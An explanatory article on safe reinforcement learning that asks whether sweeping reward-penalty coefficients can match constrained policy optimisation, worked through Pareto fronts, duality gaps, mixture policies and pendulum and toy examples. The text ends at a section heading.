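# Reward-coefficient sweeps and constrained policy optimisation in safe reinforcement learning

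## The control task and its two scores

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Safe reinforcement learning deals with controllers that must also avoid danger or stay within a budget. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot cart that has to reach a loading dock without hitting workers and should use as little battery as it can.

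Engineers can specify such a task for a learning algorithm in two ways. They can combine all the demands into one reward, with a bonus for arriving and penalties for danger and energy use, and weight each term by a coefficient. Since nobody knows the right coefficients beforehand, they train a separate controller for each of many settings and keep the one they prefer. This is called a coefficient sweep. Alternatively, they can state some of the demands as constraints with explicit limits and use an algorithm designed to respect those limits.

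Can a sweep match the best trade-offs that constrained training finds? If it can, the special algorithms only save tuning. That saving may still be large, because each coefficient tried requires a full training run, as Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) point out in *Position*, which argues for constraints over fixed penalties. If it cannot, some safe, low-cost behaviour is unreachable with any coefficient setting, and an engineer who relies on a sweep may wrongly conclude that it does not exist. The question became pressing when So, Ge and Fan (2024), in *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning*, reported that their constrained method, RC-PPO, outperformed the best trade-offs from a grid of reward coefficients.

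"Constrained policy optimisation" here means the whole family of methods that train a controller under constraints. It is also the name of one algorithm, CPO, which Achiam, Held and colleagues introduced in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017). The safety chapter of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers CPO alongside related methods, including Lagrangian methods, shields that block dangerous actions, control barrier functions and reachability analysis. The family also includes RC-PPO (Reach Constrained PPO), which searches for the smallest cost budget that still permits safe arrival.

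### A pendulum with a weak motor

In the simulated *Pendulum* task, documented by the Farama Foundation, a rod turns about a fixed pivot. It starts at a random angle with a little random speed, and a motor must swing it upright. The *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment, here the rod's angle (zero when upright) and its angular velocity. The *action* is the torque that the motor applies. The standard limit is 2 newton metres in either direction, which So and colleagues cut to 1. A motor that weak cannot lift the rod straight up from the bottom. It has to rock the rod back and forth to gain height over several swings, so there are many ways to reach the top, some much more wasteful than others.

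A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. It may be deterministic, always giving the same torque for the same state, or draw the torque at random from a distribution that depends on the state. In modern work the rule is usually a neural network, and training changes its parameters. One run of a policy is an *episode*, and the sequence of states and actions it produces is a *trajectory*. The standard pendulum episode stops after 200 steps.

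Each step brings a reward $r_t$, and the sum of rewards along a trajectory is the *return*. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of a tutorial on the subject, gives two common versions. The undiscounted return simply adds up the rewards over a fixed number of steps. The discounted return multiplies the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1:

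$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t .$$

Discounting keeps an endless sum finite and makes early rewards count for more than late ones. With the $\gamma = 0.99$ used by So and colleagues, a reward at step 100 has about 37 per cent of the weight of the same reward at step 0. The starting state is random, and often the actions are too, so training aims at the *expected* return $J(\pi)$ of a policy $\pi$, which is the average return over all the trajectories the policy might produce. States, actions, rewards, the rule by which one state leads to the next, and the distribution of starting states together make up a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

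The pendulum's standard reward is already a weighted sum:

$$r = -(\theta^2 + 0.1\,\dot\theta^2 + 0.001\,u^2),$$

with $\theta$ for the angle, $\dot\theta$ for the angular velocity and $u$ for the torque. The sizes of the terms are revealing. At its worst the angle term costs about 9.9 per step and the speed term 6.4, while the torque term never costs more than 0.004. Energy counts for next to nothing. Anyone who wants a frugal pendulum has to raise the third coefficient, and the formula gives no hint of how far.

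*Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) is a standard algorithm for raising the expected return. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) lists it among the most popular algorithms that learn from fresh trials of the current policy. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) designed it as a loop that starts by running the current policy and recording what happens. For each recorded action, the algorithm estimates the *advantage* $A_t$, which is how much more return that action brings than the policy's average choice in the same state. It then makes several passes over the data, adjusting the network to make actions with positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

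The risk is that several passes over the same data can push the policy a long way from the one that produced them, and such large updates often do damage. PPO limits the movement. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of the recorded action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big),$$

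where the clip function holds $\rho_t$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. If an action turned out well, making it more than 1.2 times as likely as before brings no further gain, so the incentive to go further disappears. A change in the wrong direction still counts in full. The clipped formula is a *surrogate objective*, meaning one that an algorithm optimises in place of the quantity its user wants, which in this case is the return itself.

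PPO therefore improves only one number, so a user who cares about arrival, danger and energy separately has to combine them in the reward.

### Reaching the goal at the lowest cost

What the user of the pendulum wants is easy enough to write down without any reward at all. So and colleagues call it the *minimum-cost reach-avoid problem*. It has a goal set $\mathcal G$ of states to reach, an unsafe set $\mathcal F$ of states never to enter, and a cost $c(x,u)$ for taking action $u$ in state $x$. The next state follows from the present one by a fixed rule $f$, with no randomness. For a given starting state $x_0$ the task is

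$$\min_{\pi,\,T}\ \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(x_t, \pi(x_t))$$

subject to

$$x_T \in \mathcal G, \qquad x_t \notin \mathcal F \ \text{ for } t = 0,\dots,T, \qquad x_{t+1} = f(x_t, \pi(x_t)).$$

The time of arrival $T$ is free, so the solver can choose a longer run if it has a lower cost. Most control problems instead fix the length of the run or let it continue forever. The goal condition also applies only at the last step. According to So and colleagues, these two features are the obstacle to using existing reinforcement-learning methods directly.

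In the pendulum task, the rod counts as having arrived when it is about to cross the upright position within the next time step of 0.05 seconds. It need not stay up. There is no unsafe set, and the cost per step is $8u^2$, except that torque below 0.1 has no cost. Ten steps at full torque cost 80 and twenty steps at half torque cost 40, so a policy that takes twice as long with half the force may incur half the cost, provided that it still gets the rod to the top. In another task from the same paper, a small quadrotor flies through a windy city, where the buildings form the unsafe set and the goal is a disc around the centre.

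Real environments are noisier than this. A worker may step in front of the warehouse cart however well it drives, so safe arrival can't be guaranteed. Pan and colleagues restate the problem for random dynamics. They define the *hitting time* as the first step at which a trajectory enters the goal set. The *reach-avoid event* occurs when this time is finite and the trajectory touches no unsafe state up to then. A policy's *reach-avoid probability* is the probability of this event under that policy. The user chooses a threshold $p$, such as 0.95. From starting states where some policy can reach the threshold, the aim is to find the lowest expected cost among policies that do. From all other starting states, the aim is to maximise the reach-avoid probability.

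### Cost against reach rate

Experimenters judge a trained policy by two scores. The *reach rate* is the share of test trajectories that enter the goal set without a safety violation on the way. A quadrotor that clips a building and then arrives counts as a failure. With enough test runs, the reach rate approximates the reach-avoid probability averaged over starting states. The rate can lie strictly between 0 and 1 even when the physics and the policy are deterministic, because the policy may succeed from some starting states and fail from others. The *cumulative cost* is the sum of the per-step costs along a trajectory. Experimenters average it over their test runs, though the averaging method varies.

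Each policy can be plotted as a point, with cumulative cost on the horizontal axis and reach rate on the vertical axis. A pendulum policy that leaves the motor off is at the far left, at zero cost, and near the bottom, because the rod's own motion carries it across only from a few starts near the top. A policy that works the motor hard on every swing may be at the top, but far to the right. The upper left corner is ideal, but no policy attains it. The *attainable set* is the set of all pairs of expected cost and reach probability that some allowed policy produces.

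*Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (Thakar, Dixit and Tumer, 2026) defines one policy as *Pareto-dominating* another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. A policy with reach rate 0.95 at cost 40 dominates one with reach rate 0.95 at cost 60. Neither the cost-40 policy nor one with reach rate 0.6 at cost 20 dominates the other, so choosing between them requires a judgement about how much arrival is worth. The attainable points that no other attainable point dominates form the *Pareto front*, which here rises from the lower left towards the right. The minimum-cost reach-avoid problem is to find the lowest-cost point on the front at which arrival is certain. In the version with a threshold, the goal is the lowest-cost point with a reach rate of at least $p$.

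Experimenters draw the front from the trained policies that no other trained policy dominates, because they cannot observe the attainable set itself. A trade-off can be missing from this front because no policy achieves it, because no coefficient setting favours it, or because the training run that should have found it went badly.

### A price or a limit

The first of the two ways of training for a good point in this plane is to set a price. A *scalarised reward* is a weighted sum of several objectives, and the version that So and colleagues give to ordinary PPO is

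$$r(x_t) - \beta\big(C_{\text{fail}}\,\mathbf 1[x_t \in \mathcal F] + c(x_t,u_t)\big).$$

Here $r$ is the reward for reaching the goal, the indicator $\mathbf 1[x_t \in \mathcal F]$ is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, $C_{\text{fail}}$ is the size of the safety penalty, and $\beta$ weights the penalty and the cost together against the reward. The main comparison uses 20 for both the arrival bonus and $C_{\text{fail}}$, and tests $\beta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 10$.

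Simple arithmetic shows the effect of $\beta$ on the pendulum task. Suppose there is no discounting and the episode ends when the pendulum reaches the top, so the policy collects the bonus once. With $\beta = 0.1$, each step at full torque reduces the reward by 0.8 units, and the bonus offsets 25 such steps. With $\beta = 10$, each step at full torque reduces the reward by 80 units, four times the bonus, so leaving the motor off gives a higher return than using full torque even once. Both settings fit the description "reach the top and save energy" in some sense, but they favour very different behaviour.

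The second way is to set a limit. A *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, is a Markov decision process with added cost functions and a ceiling on each. Achiam and colleagues define its solution as the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cumulative costs all stay at or below their ceilings. So and colleagues write their task in this form as

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{\mathcal F}(\pi) \le 0, \qquad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

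where $J_r$ is the expected discounted reward for reaching the goal, $J_{\mathcal F}$ the expected discounted penalty for unsafe states, and $J_c$ the expected discounted cost. The number $d$ is the *cost limit*.

This CMDP is itself a surrogate for the original problem. It rewards arrival and limits cost, whereas the original problem requires arrival and minimises cost. This suits an engineer who knows the battery's capacity and can use it as $d$. It is less useful to one who wants the lowest-cost successful swing, because she does not know what that swing costs. If she sets $d$ too low, no policy can both arrive and stay within the limit, and if she sets it too high, the policy ignores cost. She may end up sweeping over values of $d$ much as her colleague sweeps over values of $\beta$, although $d$ at least has the same units as the cost, while $\beta$ can only be interpreted relative to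 the scale of the rest of the reward.

Prices and limits are closer relatives than they look. A standard way of handling the cost limit is to move it into the objective with a weight $\lambda \ge 0$, the *Lagrange multiplier*:

$$J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

Many constrained methods adjust $\lambda$ during training, raising it while the policy exceeds the limit $d$ and lowering it while the policy is below the limit. If $\lambda$ is fixed instead, the term $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy, so it does not affect which policy is best and can be dropped. The objective is then the expected return of the reward $r - \lambda c$. For the pendulum, which has no unsafe set, this is the scalarised reward with $\beta = \lambda$. Ramirez and colleagues accordingly treat the fixed penalty as the special case of a multiplier that never changes.

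The shape of the attainable set determines whether a sweep over enough values of $\beta$ must eventually find the right multiplier, and with it the constrained solution. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that fixed weights can reach every point of the front because the set of achievable returns is convex, while Ramirez and colleagues show that in non-convex problems fixed weights can miss the constrained solution.

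## Which trade-offs a weighted reward can and cannot produce

Both statements are correct, because they concern different sets of policies. Fixed weights can find every point of the front if the attainable set is convex, which depends on which policies are allowed. Suppose for now that the training reward combines only the two scores on the plot, so that a policy with expected cost $C$ and reach probability $P$ has expected return $P - \lambda C$ for some weight $\lambda \ge 0$.

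### A line pushed against the attainable set

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers et al., 2013) defines a scalarisation function as any rule that turns several scores into one number. The weighted sum is the linear case. All points with the same weighted score $k$ lie on the straight line $P = k + \lambda C$, whose slope $\lambda$ is the weight on energy use. Raising $k$ moves the line up without tilting it, so the best points for a given $\lambda$ are the last ones the line touches before it leaves the attainable set. When $\lambda$ is small, the line is nearly flat and these points are near the top of the set, where policies arrive often and use a lot of energy. When $\lambda$ is large, the line is steep and they are at the far left, where policies use little energy and seldom arrive.

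A Pareto point that some such line touches last is a *supported point*, but not all Pareto points are supported. Suppose that only three pendulum controllers exist. The idle one leaves the motor off, has cost 0 and gets the rod to the top in 10 per cent of episodes. The gentle one has cost 20 and succeeds in 40 per cent. The hard one has cost 40 and succeeds in 90 per cent. None dominates another, so all three are on the front. For the gentle controller to have the highest weighted reward, it must beat the idle one, which requires $0.4 - 20\lambda > 0.1$, or $\lambda < 0.015$, and the hard one, which requires $0.4 - 20\lambda > 0.9 - 40\lambda$, or $\lambda > 0.025$. No $\lambda$ satisfies both conditions, so a finer grid would not help. On the plot, the straight line from the idle point to the hard point passes through a success rate of 0.5 at cost 20, and the gentle controller lies below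 it at 0.4.

A *mixture policy*, which picks one of several policies at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end, can fill the dent. Choosing between the idle and hard controllers with equal probability gives an expected cost of 20 and a success rate of 0.5, which dominates the gentle controller. Once mixtures count as policies, the gentle controller is no longer on the front, so the sweep missed nothing of value by not finding it. Other probabilities give all the other points on the line from idle to hard.

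### Why randomised policies leave no dents

The coin argument carries over to any set of policies, but it seems to need an odd kind of controller that flips a coin and then remembers the result. In an ordinary Markov decision process it does not. The proof uses the *occupancy measure* of a policy, which records how much of its discounted time the policy spends taking each action in each state:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

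The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the entries add up to 1. To get the expected return for any reward $r$, multiply each entry by the reward for that state and action and add up:

$$(1-\gamma)\,J_r(\pi) = \sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

A policy that spends 20 per cent of its discounted time on an action with reward 1, and the rest on actions with reward 0, has a return of 20 when $\gamma = 0.99$. The return is linear in the occupancy measure, but it depends on the policy's action probabilities in a more complicated way, because each choice changes which states come later. The same occupancy measure gives the expected cost, or any other expected discounted sum.

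The next step is to show that the occupancy measures form a convex set, meaning that the average of any two of them, with any weights, is again the occupancy measure of some policy. Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* goes through the argument for finitely many states and actions. The time spent in a state has to balance the time flowing into it:

$$\sum_a \rho(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'}\rho(s',a')\,p(s \mid s',a'),$$

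where $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$ and $p(s \mid s',a')$ is the probability of moving there from $s'$ after action $a'$. These equations are linear, so an average of two solutions is also a solution. Conversely, every non-negative solution belongs to a policy. To recover it, let the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ be $\rho(s,a)$ divided by the total for that state. This policy draws its actions at random step by step and needs no memory, yet it has the same expected return and cost as the coin toss at the start.

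A single policy that matches a random choice between two policies usually does not use the plain average of their action probabilities. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) gives the exact conversion for long-run average costs and two deterministic policies that differ in a single state. Suppose a fair coin decides which policy to run, and the first spends 10 per cent of its time in that state while the second spends 30 per cent. The matching policy then follows the first policy there with probability 0.25, not 0.5, because the second accounts for three-quarters of the time spent in that state.

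The set of occupancy measures is convex, and return and cost are linear in the occupancy measure, so the set of attainable returns and costs is also convex. Through any point on its boundary there is a straight line with the whole set on one side. No attainable point has both a higher return and a lower cost than a Pareto point, so with return plotted against cost, at least one such line through a Pareto point does not slope downwards. The slope of that line is the cost coefficient that makes the point optimal for the weighted reward.

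Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, prove that for fixed-length episodes with finitely many states and actions, and with randomised policies allowed, a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximises the weighted reward for some strictly positive weights. If some weights may be zero, the maximisers also include policies that could be improved on one score without loss on the other. For example, if a pendulum is trained with zero weight on energy use, every policy that always reaches the target is optimal, including those that waste most of their torque.

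### Zero duality gap

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove a corresponding result in the language of limits, for continuous states and actions. Take the problem of maximising $J_r(\pi)$ with the expected cost $J_c(\pi)$ at most $d$. For each price, define

$$D(\lambda) = \max_\pi\ \big[\,J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\,\big].$$

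A policy within the limit has $J_c(\pi) - d \le 0$, so the bracketed expression is at least as large as the policy's return. $D(\lambda)$ is therefore never below the constrained optimum. The *duality gap* is the smallest value of $D(\lambda)$ over all $\lambda \ge 0$ minus the constrained optimum.

On the plot, $D(\lambda)$ is the height at which the touching line with slope $\lambda$ crosses the vertical line at cost $d$. The smallest such height is the top of the attainable set at $d$ once straight lines have been drawn across its dents, so the gap is the depth of the dent at $d$. For the three pendulum controllers without mixtures and a cost limit of 20, the straight line is at 0.5 and the best permitted controller is at 0.4, so the gap is 0.1.

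Paternain and colleagues show that the duality gap is zero if the rewards are bounded, some policy satisfies every constraint with some margin (*Slater's condition*), and the policy class includes every rule that assigns a probability distribution over actions to each state. The proof uses the convexity of the set of occupancy measures to show that the best attainable return is a concave function of the constraint limits. They conclude that varying the weights traces the same Pareto front as varying the limits, but that the relation between a given weight and a given limit is not simple.

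In the reach-avoid task, a cost limit on the pendulum satisfies Slater's condition, because leaving the motor off incurs zero cost, which is strictly below any positive limit. The safety constraint that So and colleagues write as $J_{\mathcal F}(\pi) \le 0$ fails the condition, because the penalty is never negative and so no policy can satisfy the constraint strictly. This failure doesn't matter in a finite problem, where the constrained problem is a linear programme and so has no duality gap whenever a solution exists. In a continuous problem, the theorem does not cover the constraint as written, and approaching perfect safety may require an ever larger penalty.

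The condition on the policy class is harder to meet, because a neural network cannot represent every possible distribution. Paternain and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem for networks that can match any policy's action probabilities to within a total error of $\epsilon$ in every state. The resulting loss is at most proportional to $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\epsilon$ when $\gamma = 0.99$, but a larger network can reduce $\epsilon$. They concede that the networks in common use may not be rich enough, because most output only the mean of a distribution and sometimes its variance. A bell curve has a single peak, so it cannot represent a policy that applies full torque left half the time and full torque right the other half, and the proof may rely on this kind of randomising.

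The same paper illustrates the effect with a small experiment in which a simulated agent must cross a grid by one of two bridges. The shorter route uses an unsafe bridge, which the agent must avoid with 99 per cent probability. When Paternain and colleagues solved the weighted problem exactly at each penalty weight, the duality gap vanished. When they replaced the exact solution with a single gradient step, the gap closed more slowly. They also restricted the policy to one rule of behaviour for each group of neighbouring squares. The gap grew as the groups became larger, and with very large groups the agent could not learn a successful route.

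### When randomising is ruled out

Without randomising, or in optimisation problems outside reinforcement learning where there is no expectation to average over, a dent in the front can make every trade-off between its two ends unreachable with a weighted objective. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. Increasing $x$ lowers $\cos x$ and raises $\sin x$, so the optimum is exactly at the limit, where $x^* = \arcsin \epsilon$. For $\epsilon = 0.6$, $x^* \approx 0.64$ and the objective is 0.8.

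Suppose we replace the limit with a non-negative weight $c$ and minimise $\cos x + c \sin x$. This function is concave on the interval, so its minimum is at an endpoint. Its value is 1 at $x = 0$ and $c$ at $x = \pi/2$. A weight below 1 therefore gives $x = \pi/2$, which violates the limit because the sine is 1 there. A weight above 1 gives $x = 0$, which leaves the whole allowance unused. At a weight of exactly 1, the two endpoints tie. A sweep over $c$ can therefore return only these two endpoints, however many weights it tries, and neither solves the constrained problem.

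The correct Lagrange multiplier does no better. For $\epsilon = 0.6$ it is $0.6/0.8 = 0.75$. With this multiplier, the penalised objective is 1 at the left end of the interval, 0.75 at the right end and $0.8 + 0.75 \times 0.6 = 1.25$ at the constrained solution $x^*$. The slope is zero at $x^*$, as it should be, but $x^*$ is the maximum over the interval, so minimising the penalised objective does not select it.

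Randomising would repair this example too, but the limit would hold only on average, which matters for safety. Choosing $x = \pi/2$ with probability 0.6 and $x = 0$ otherwise gives an average sine of 0.6, within the limit, and an average cosine of 0.4, half of the best deterministic value. But in 60 per cent of cases the sine is 1, far above the limit. The average may be all that matters if the limit applies to a battery that the operator recharges from a shared supply, but the mixture is useless if the limit is the capacity of one battery.

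There are other reasons to want a deterministic controller. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives the example of medical treatment, where it is hard to explain to practitioners why a random number should decide part of the therapy. Szepesvári raises similar problems of accountability for websites and autonomous driving. Someone who rules out randomising for such reasons has a use for the gentle controller in the dent, which no weighted sum can produce.

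Allowing only deterministic policies can greatly lower the achievable value in problems with few states and actions. Such problems have only finitely many deterministic policies, so the policies' scores are isolated points. Szepesvári shows that in a constrained problem this restriction can lower the achievable value by as much as the difference between the best policy's value and the worst's. Even checking whether any deterministic policy satisfies the constraints is NP-hard in general, because the problem of finding a route that visits every point of a network exactly once can be written as such a check.

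*Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (Feinberg and Piunovskiy, 2018) proves that deterministic policies can achieve every combination of expected returns that randomised policies can, provided that the process is *atomless*. In an atomless process, no single state has positive probability, either as the starting state or as the next state after any action. The pendulum has infinitely many states and starts at a random angle, but these properties alone do not guarantee that the condition holds for the next state. The theorem also covers tasks that end, under a further condition that controls their duration. Roughly speaking, randomness in the state can replace randomness in the policy. A deterministic policy can act one way in some states and another way in others, with the two groups chosen so that the average returns match those of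 the randomised policy.

The condition on the next state is essential. In the pendulum task, a fixed rule determines the next state from the present one, so that next state has probability 1 and the process is not atomless, however widely the starting angles are spread. To see why this matters, suppose that every starting state leads to the same second state, where the controller must choose between an idle action and a hard one. A deterministic policy can then produce only two outcomes and nothing between them, because the second state contains no information about the random start that could be used to vary the choice.

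Noise in the dynamics can restore the condition. Rozada, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs*, argue that the condition is mild in practice because physical systems usually have continuous random disturbances. They use it to prove that constrained problems have zero duality gap even when only deterministic policies are allowed, as long as some policy satisfies the constraint by some margin. A robot in gusty wind may well meet the condition, but a noise-free simulator does not, although its trade-off front may still be convex for other reasons.

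### Ties along a straight edge

Even when every Pareto point is supported, a weight may not single out the one the user wants. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) shows that the attainable set of a finite discounted problem is a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides, assuming that an episode can start in any state. Each corner belongs to a deterministic policy. With two scores, the front is a chain of straight edges joining neighbouring corners, which almost always differ in the action taken in a single state.

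As the coefficient changes, the touching line tilts and moves along this chain. It rests on one corner over a range of coefficients, lies flat against an edge at one particular coefficient, and then moves to the next corner. Points inside an edge are optimal only at that one coefficient, where they tie with each other and with both corners. Roijers and colleagues recall the standard result that any problem with a single discounted reward has a deterministic optimal policy. An algorithm that searches for such a policy can therefore return a corner at every coefficient and still be correct.

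Szepesvári's two-state example shows the consequence. In the left state the controller can stay or move right, and in the right state it can only stay. The objective reward is 1 for moving right, 1 for being in the right state and 0 for staying left. The constraint reward is the same except that moving right brings $-1$. Its expected value must be at least 0. Set $\gamma = 0$, so that only the first step counts, let the episode start on the left with probability 0.75, and let $p$ be the probability of staying when on the left. The two expected returns are

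$$V_0 = 0.75(1-p) + 0.25 = 1 - 0.75p, \qquad V_1 = -0.75(1-p) + 0.25 = 0.75p - 0.5.$$

The constraint $V_1 \ge 0$ requires $p \ge 2/3$, and the objective falls as $p$ rises. The constrained optimum is therefore to stay left with probability $2/3$, which gives an objective of 0.5.

With a multiplier of 1, the weighted sum is $V_0 + V_1 = 0.5$ for every value of $p$. In the left state, the combined reward is 0 for staying and $1 - 1 = 0$ for moving, so neither action is better. For any multiplier below 1, the best policy always moves right, which gives an objective of 1 but violates the constraint with $V_1 = -0.5$. For any multiplier above 1, the best policy always stays, which satisfies the constraint with slack but gives an objective of 0.25, half the best value the constraint allows.

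| Multiplier | Best $p$ | Objective $V_0$ | Constraint $V_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Exactly 1 | any | 0.25 to 1 | −0.5 to 0.25 |
| Above 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Constrained optimum | 2/3 | 0.5 | 0 |

Knowing the right multiplier in advance is therefore not enough. Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays each move with equal probability, every strategy breaks even, but only that same random strategy is safe if the opponent adapts. Rozada and colleagues make the same point about continuous problems, where a zero duality gap guarantees the right optimal value, but a maximiser at the optimal multiplier may still violate the constraint. Constrained algorithms must also handle these ties, for example by continually updating the multiplier or adding it to the state.

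Someone running a sweep can reach the constrained optimum without further training. Any grid with coefficients on both sides of 1 finds the two corner policies, always-stay and always-move. Choosing between them at random before each episode, with probability $2/3$ for always-stay and $1/3$ for always-move, gives an objective of $\tfrac23 \times 0.25 + \tfrac13 \times 1 = 0.5$ and a constraint value of exactly 0. This mixture is the constrained optimum. In any finite problem with two scores, every point on the front can be reached by a corner policy or a random choice between two of them.

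Qiu and colleagues recommend Tchebycheff scalarisation, which can avoid the tie without a separate mixing step. It weights each score's shortfall from its best possible value and minimises the largest weighted shortfall. In their example, two actions have reward pairs $(0.2, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, 0.2)$. An equally weighted sum gives every mixture of the actions a score of 0.5. Under the Tchebycheff rule, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 select the mixture that takes the second action about 70 per cent of the time, and other weights select other mixtures. The rule can also find points in dents in the frontier when only deterministic policies are allowed. However, the maximum of several expected totals is not itself a total of per-step rewards, so an engineer cannot just put it in the reward and run ordinary PPO.

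The pendulum's random start reduces the problem of ties. In an idealised version with no discounting, no time limit and perfect training, the controller collects the bonus of 20 once, on arrival, and each starting state has a lowest cost $c$ at which the rod can reach the top. Swinging up earns $20 - \beta c$ and staying idle earns 0, so the best policy swings up exactly when $c < 20/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$ it swings up from every start with a lowest cost under 200, and with $\beta = 10$ only from those under 2. If $c$ varies smoothly over the starting states, lowering $\beta$ adds starts gradually, in order of increasing $c$. The front is then a smooth curve, and each $\beta$ picks one point on it without randomising.

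When $\beta$ is low enough, the policy swings up from every start at the lowest possible cost, which solves the minimum-cost reach-avoid problem. In this ideal version, the solution is a supported point provided that the highest of these costs is finite, and any smaller positive $\beta$ gives the same policy. If a real sweep fails to find it, the reason must be something that the ideal version leaves out.

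### Dynamics known only within limits

Convexity requires both scores to be linear in the same occupancy measure. This holds under random dynamics as long as the transition probabilities are fixed. It fails in *robust* reinforcement learning, where the engineer does not know the probabilities and plans for the worst case. The occupancy measure then depends on which probabilities are worst, and these may differ between the objective and the constraint.

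*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-state problem where this produces a duality gap. The controller starts at home. One action keeps it there. The other takes it away with a probability known only to lie between 0.25 and 0.75, and after one step away it always returns. The objective reward is 1 for each step at home, and the constraint reward is 1 for each step away. The worst case is therefore a probability of 0.75 for the objective and 0.25 for the constraint. No single environment has both probabilities, but each score is calculated using its own worst case.

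Ma and colleagues illustrate the gap with a required constraint return of 1, for which their formulas give a difference of 21/22. With their discount factor of 0.5, however, no policy can guarantee more than 2/9, so that requirement is impossible to meet. The underlying point survives with a feasible number. If $v$ is the guaranteed constraint return, their formulas reduce to a guaranteed objective of

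$$\frac{2 - v}{1 + v}.$$

This curve falls from 2 at $v = 0$, where the controller never leaves, to about 1.455 at $v = 2/9$, where it always tries to leave. Between these points, the curve lies below the straight line joining them. For a required return of 0.1, the best policy that randomises its action at each step achieves 1.727, while the minimum of the dual function is 1.755. Although this gap is small, every policy between the two extremes is unsupported, so a sweep over fixed weights can only produce "never leave" or "always try to leave".

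When the dynamics were known, randomising at each step was enough to make the set of achievable values convex. It is not enough here, but choosing a policy at random at the start of the episode still is. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) defines the robust value of a mixture policy as the average of its components' worst-case values. The value is then linear in the mixing probabilities, and the duality gap is again zero under Slater's condition. In the two-state problem, suppose the controller decides at the start either to try to leave at every step, with probability 0.45, or never to leave. This guarantees the required 0.1 and an objective of 1.755, exactly the dual value. Whether a robust problem has a gap therefore depends on whether the controller may choose a policy at random and keep it for the whole episode.

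### Optimal for some weight, or returned by a sweep

A point is supported if some weight makes it optimal. A sweep can still miss supported points because it tries a limited number of weights and trains a policy imperfectly at each.

A sweep can miss a useful controller if its grid is too coarse. If the gentle pendulum controller succeeded in 52 per cent of episodes instead of 40, it would lie just above the line between the idle and hard controllers. It would then be supported, but only for penalty coefficients between 0.019 and 0.021. A sweep over 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 would return the hard controller twice and the idle one once. An engineer who saw the cost jump from 40 to 0 might conclude that nothing useful lies between.

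Choosing each new weight based on earlier results is more efficient than using a fixed grid. Li and colleagues describe optimistic linear support, a method that tries the weight with the most room for improvement over the policies found so far. Once the idle and hard controllers are known, that weight is the slope of the line joining them, $0.8/40 = 0.02$, and training with it finds the gentle controller immediately. Even a guided search takes several runs. Ramirez and colleagues reproduce an example from earlier work in which the aim was to train a neural network with half of its parameters removed. Searching for the right penalty by repeatedly halving the interval took seven complete training runs to come within one percentage point of that target.

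A sweep can also vary too few coefficients. The scalarised reward of So and colleagues multiplies both the safety penalty and the cost by $\beta$. A task with an unsafe set has three quantities to balance, and so two independent ratios between them. Changing $\beta$ while holding $C_{\text{fail}}$ fixed leaves the ratio of safety to cost unchanged, so the sweep may never find a policy that is optimal at a different ratio.

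Finally, training may not find the best policy for a given weight. The supporting-line argument assumes that training reaches the global maximum of the weighted return, but PPO improves a network in small steps and can stop well short of that maximum. In the two-bridge experiment, the gap closed more slowly when single gradient steps replaced exact solutions, which is a mild form of this problem.

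When a constrained method produces a policy that no swept policy dominates, its position relative to the straight lines joining neighbouring sweep points can distinguish some of these explanations. If the policy lies below the lines, choosing randomly between two swept policies, with suitable probabilities, would match or beat it on both scores, so the sweep lacked only this mixing. If it lies above them, its weighted return at some weight is higher than that of every swept policy. The optimum at that weight must be at least as good, so either the sweep included no weight close enough or training failed there, and a dent in the front cannot be the explanation. This inference holds for any attainable set, convex or not, but only if the two plotted scores are the same quantities that are summed in the training reward.

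## How the trained reward can differ from cost and reach rate

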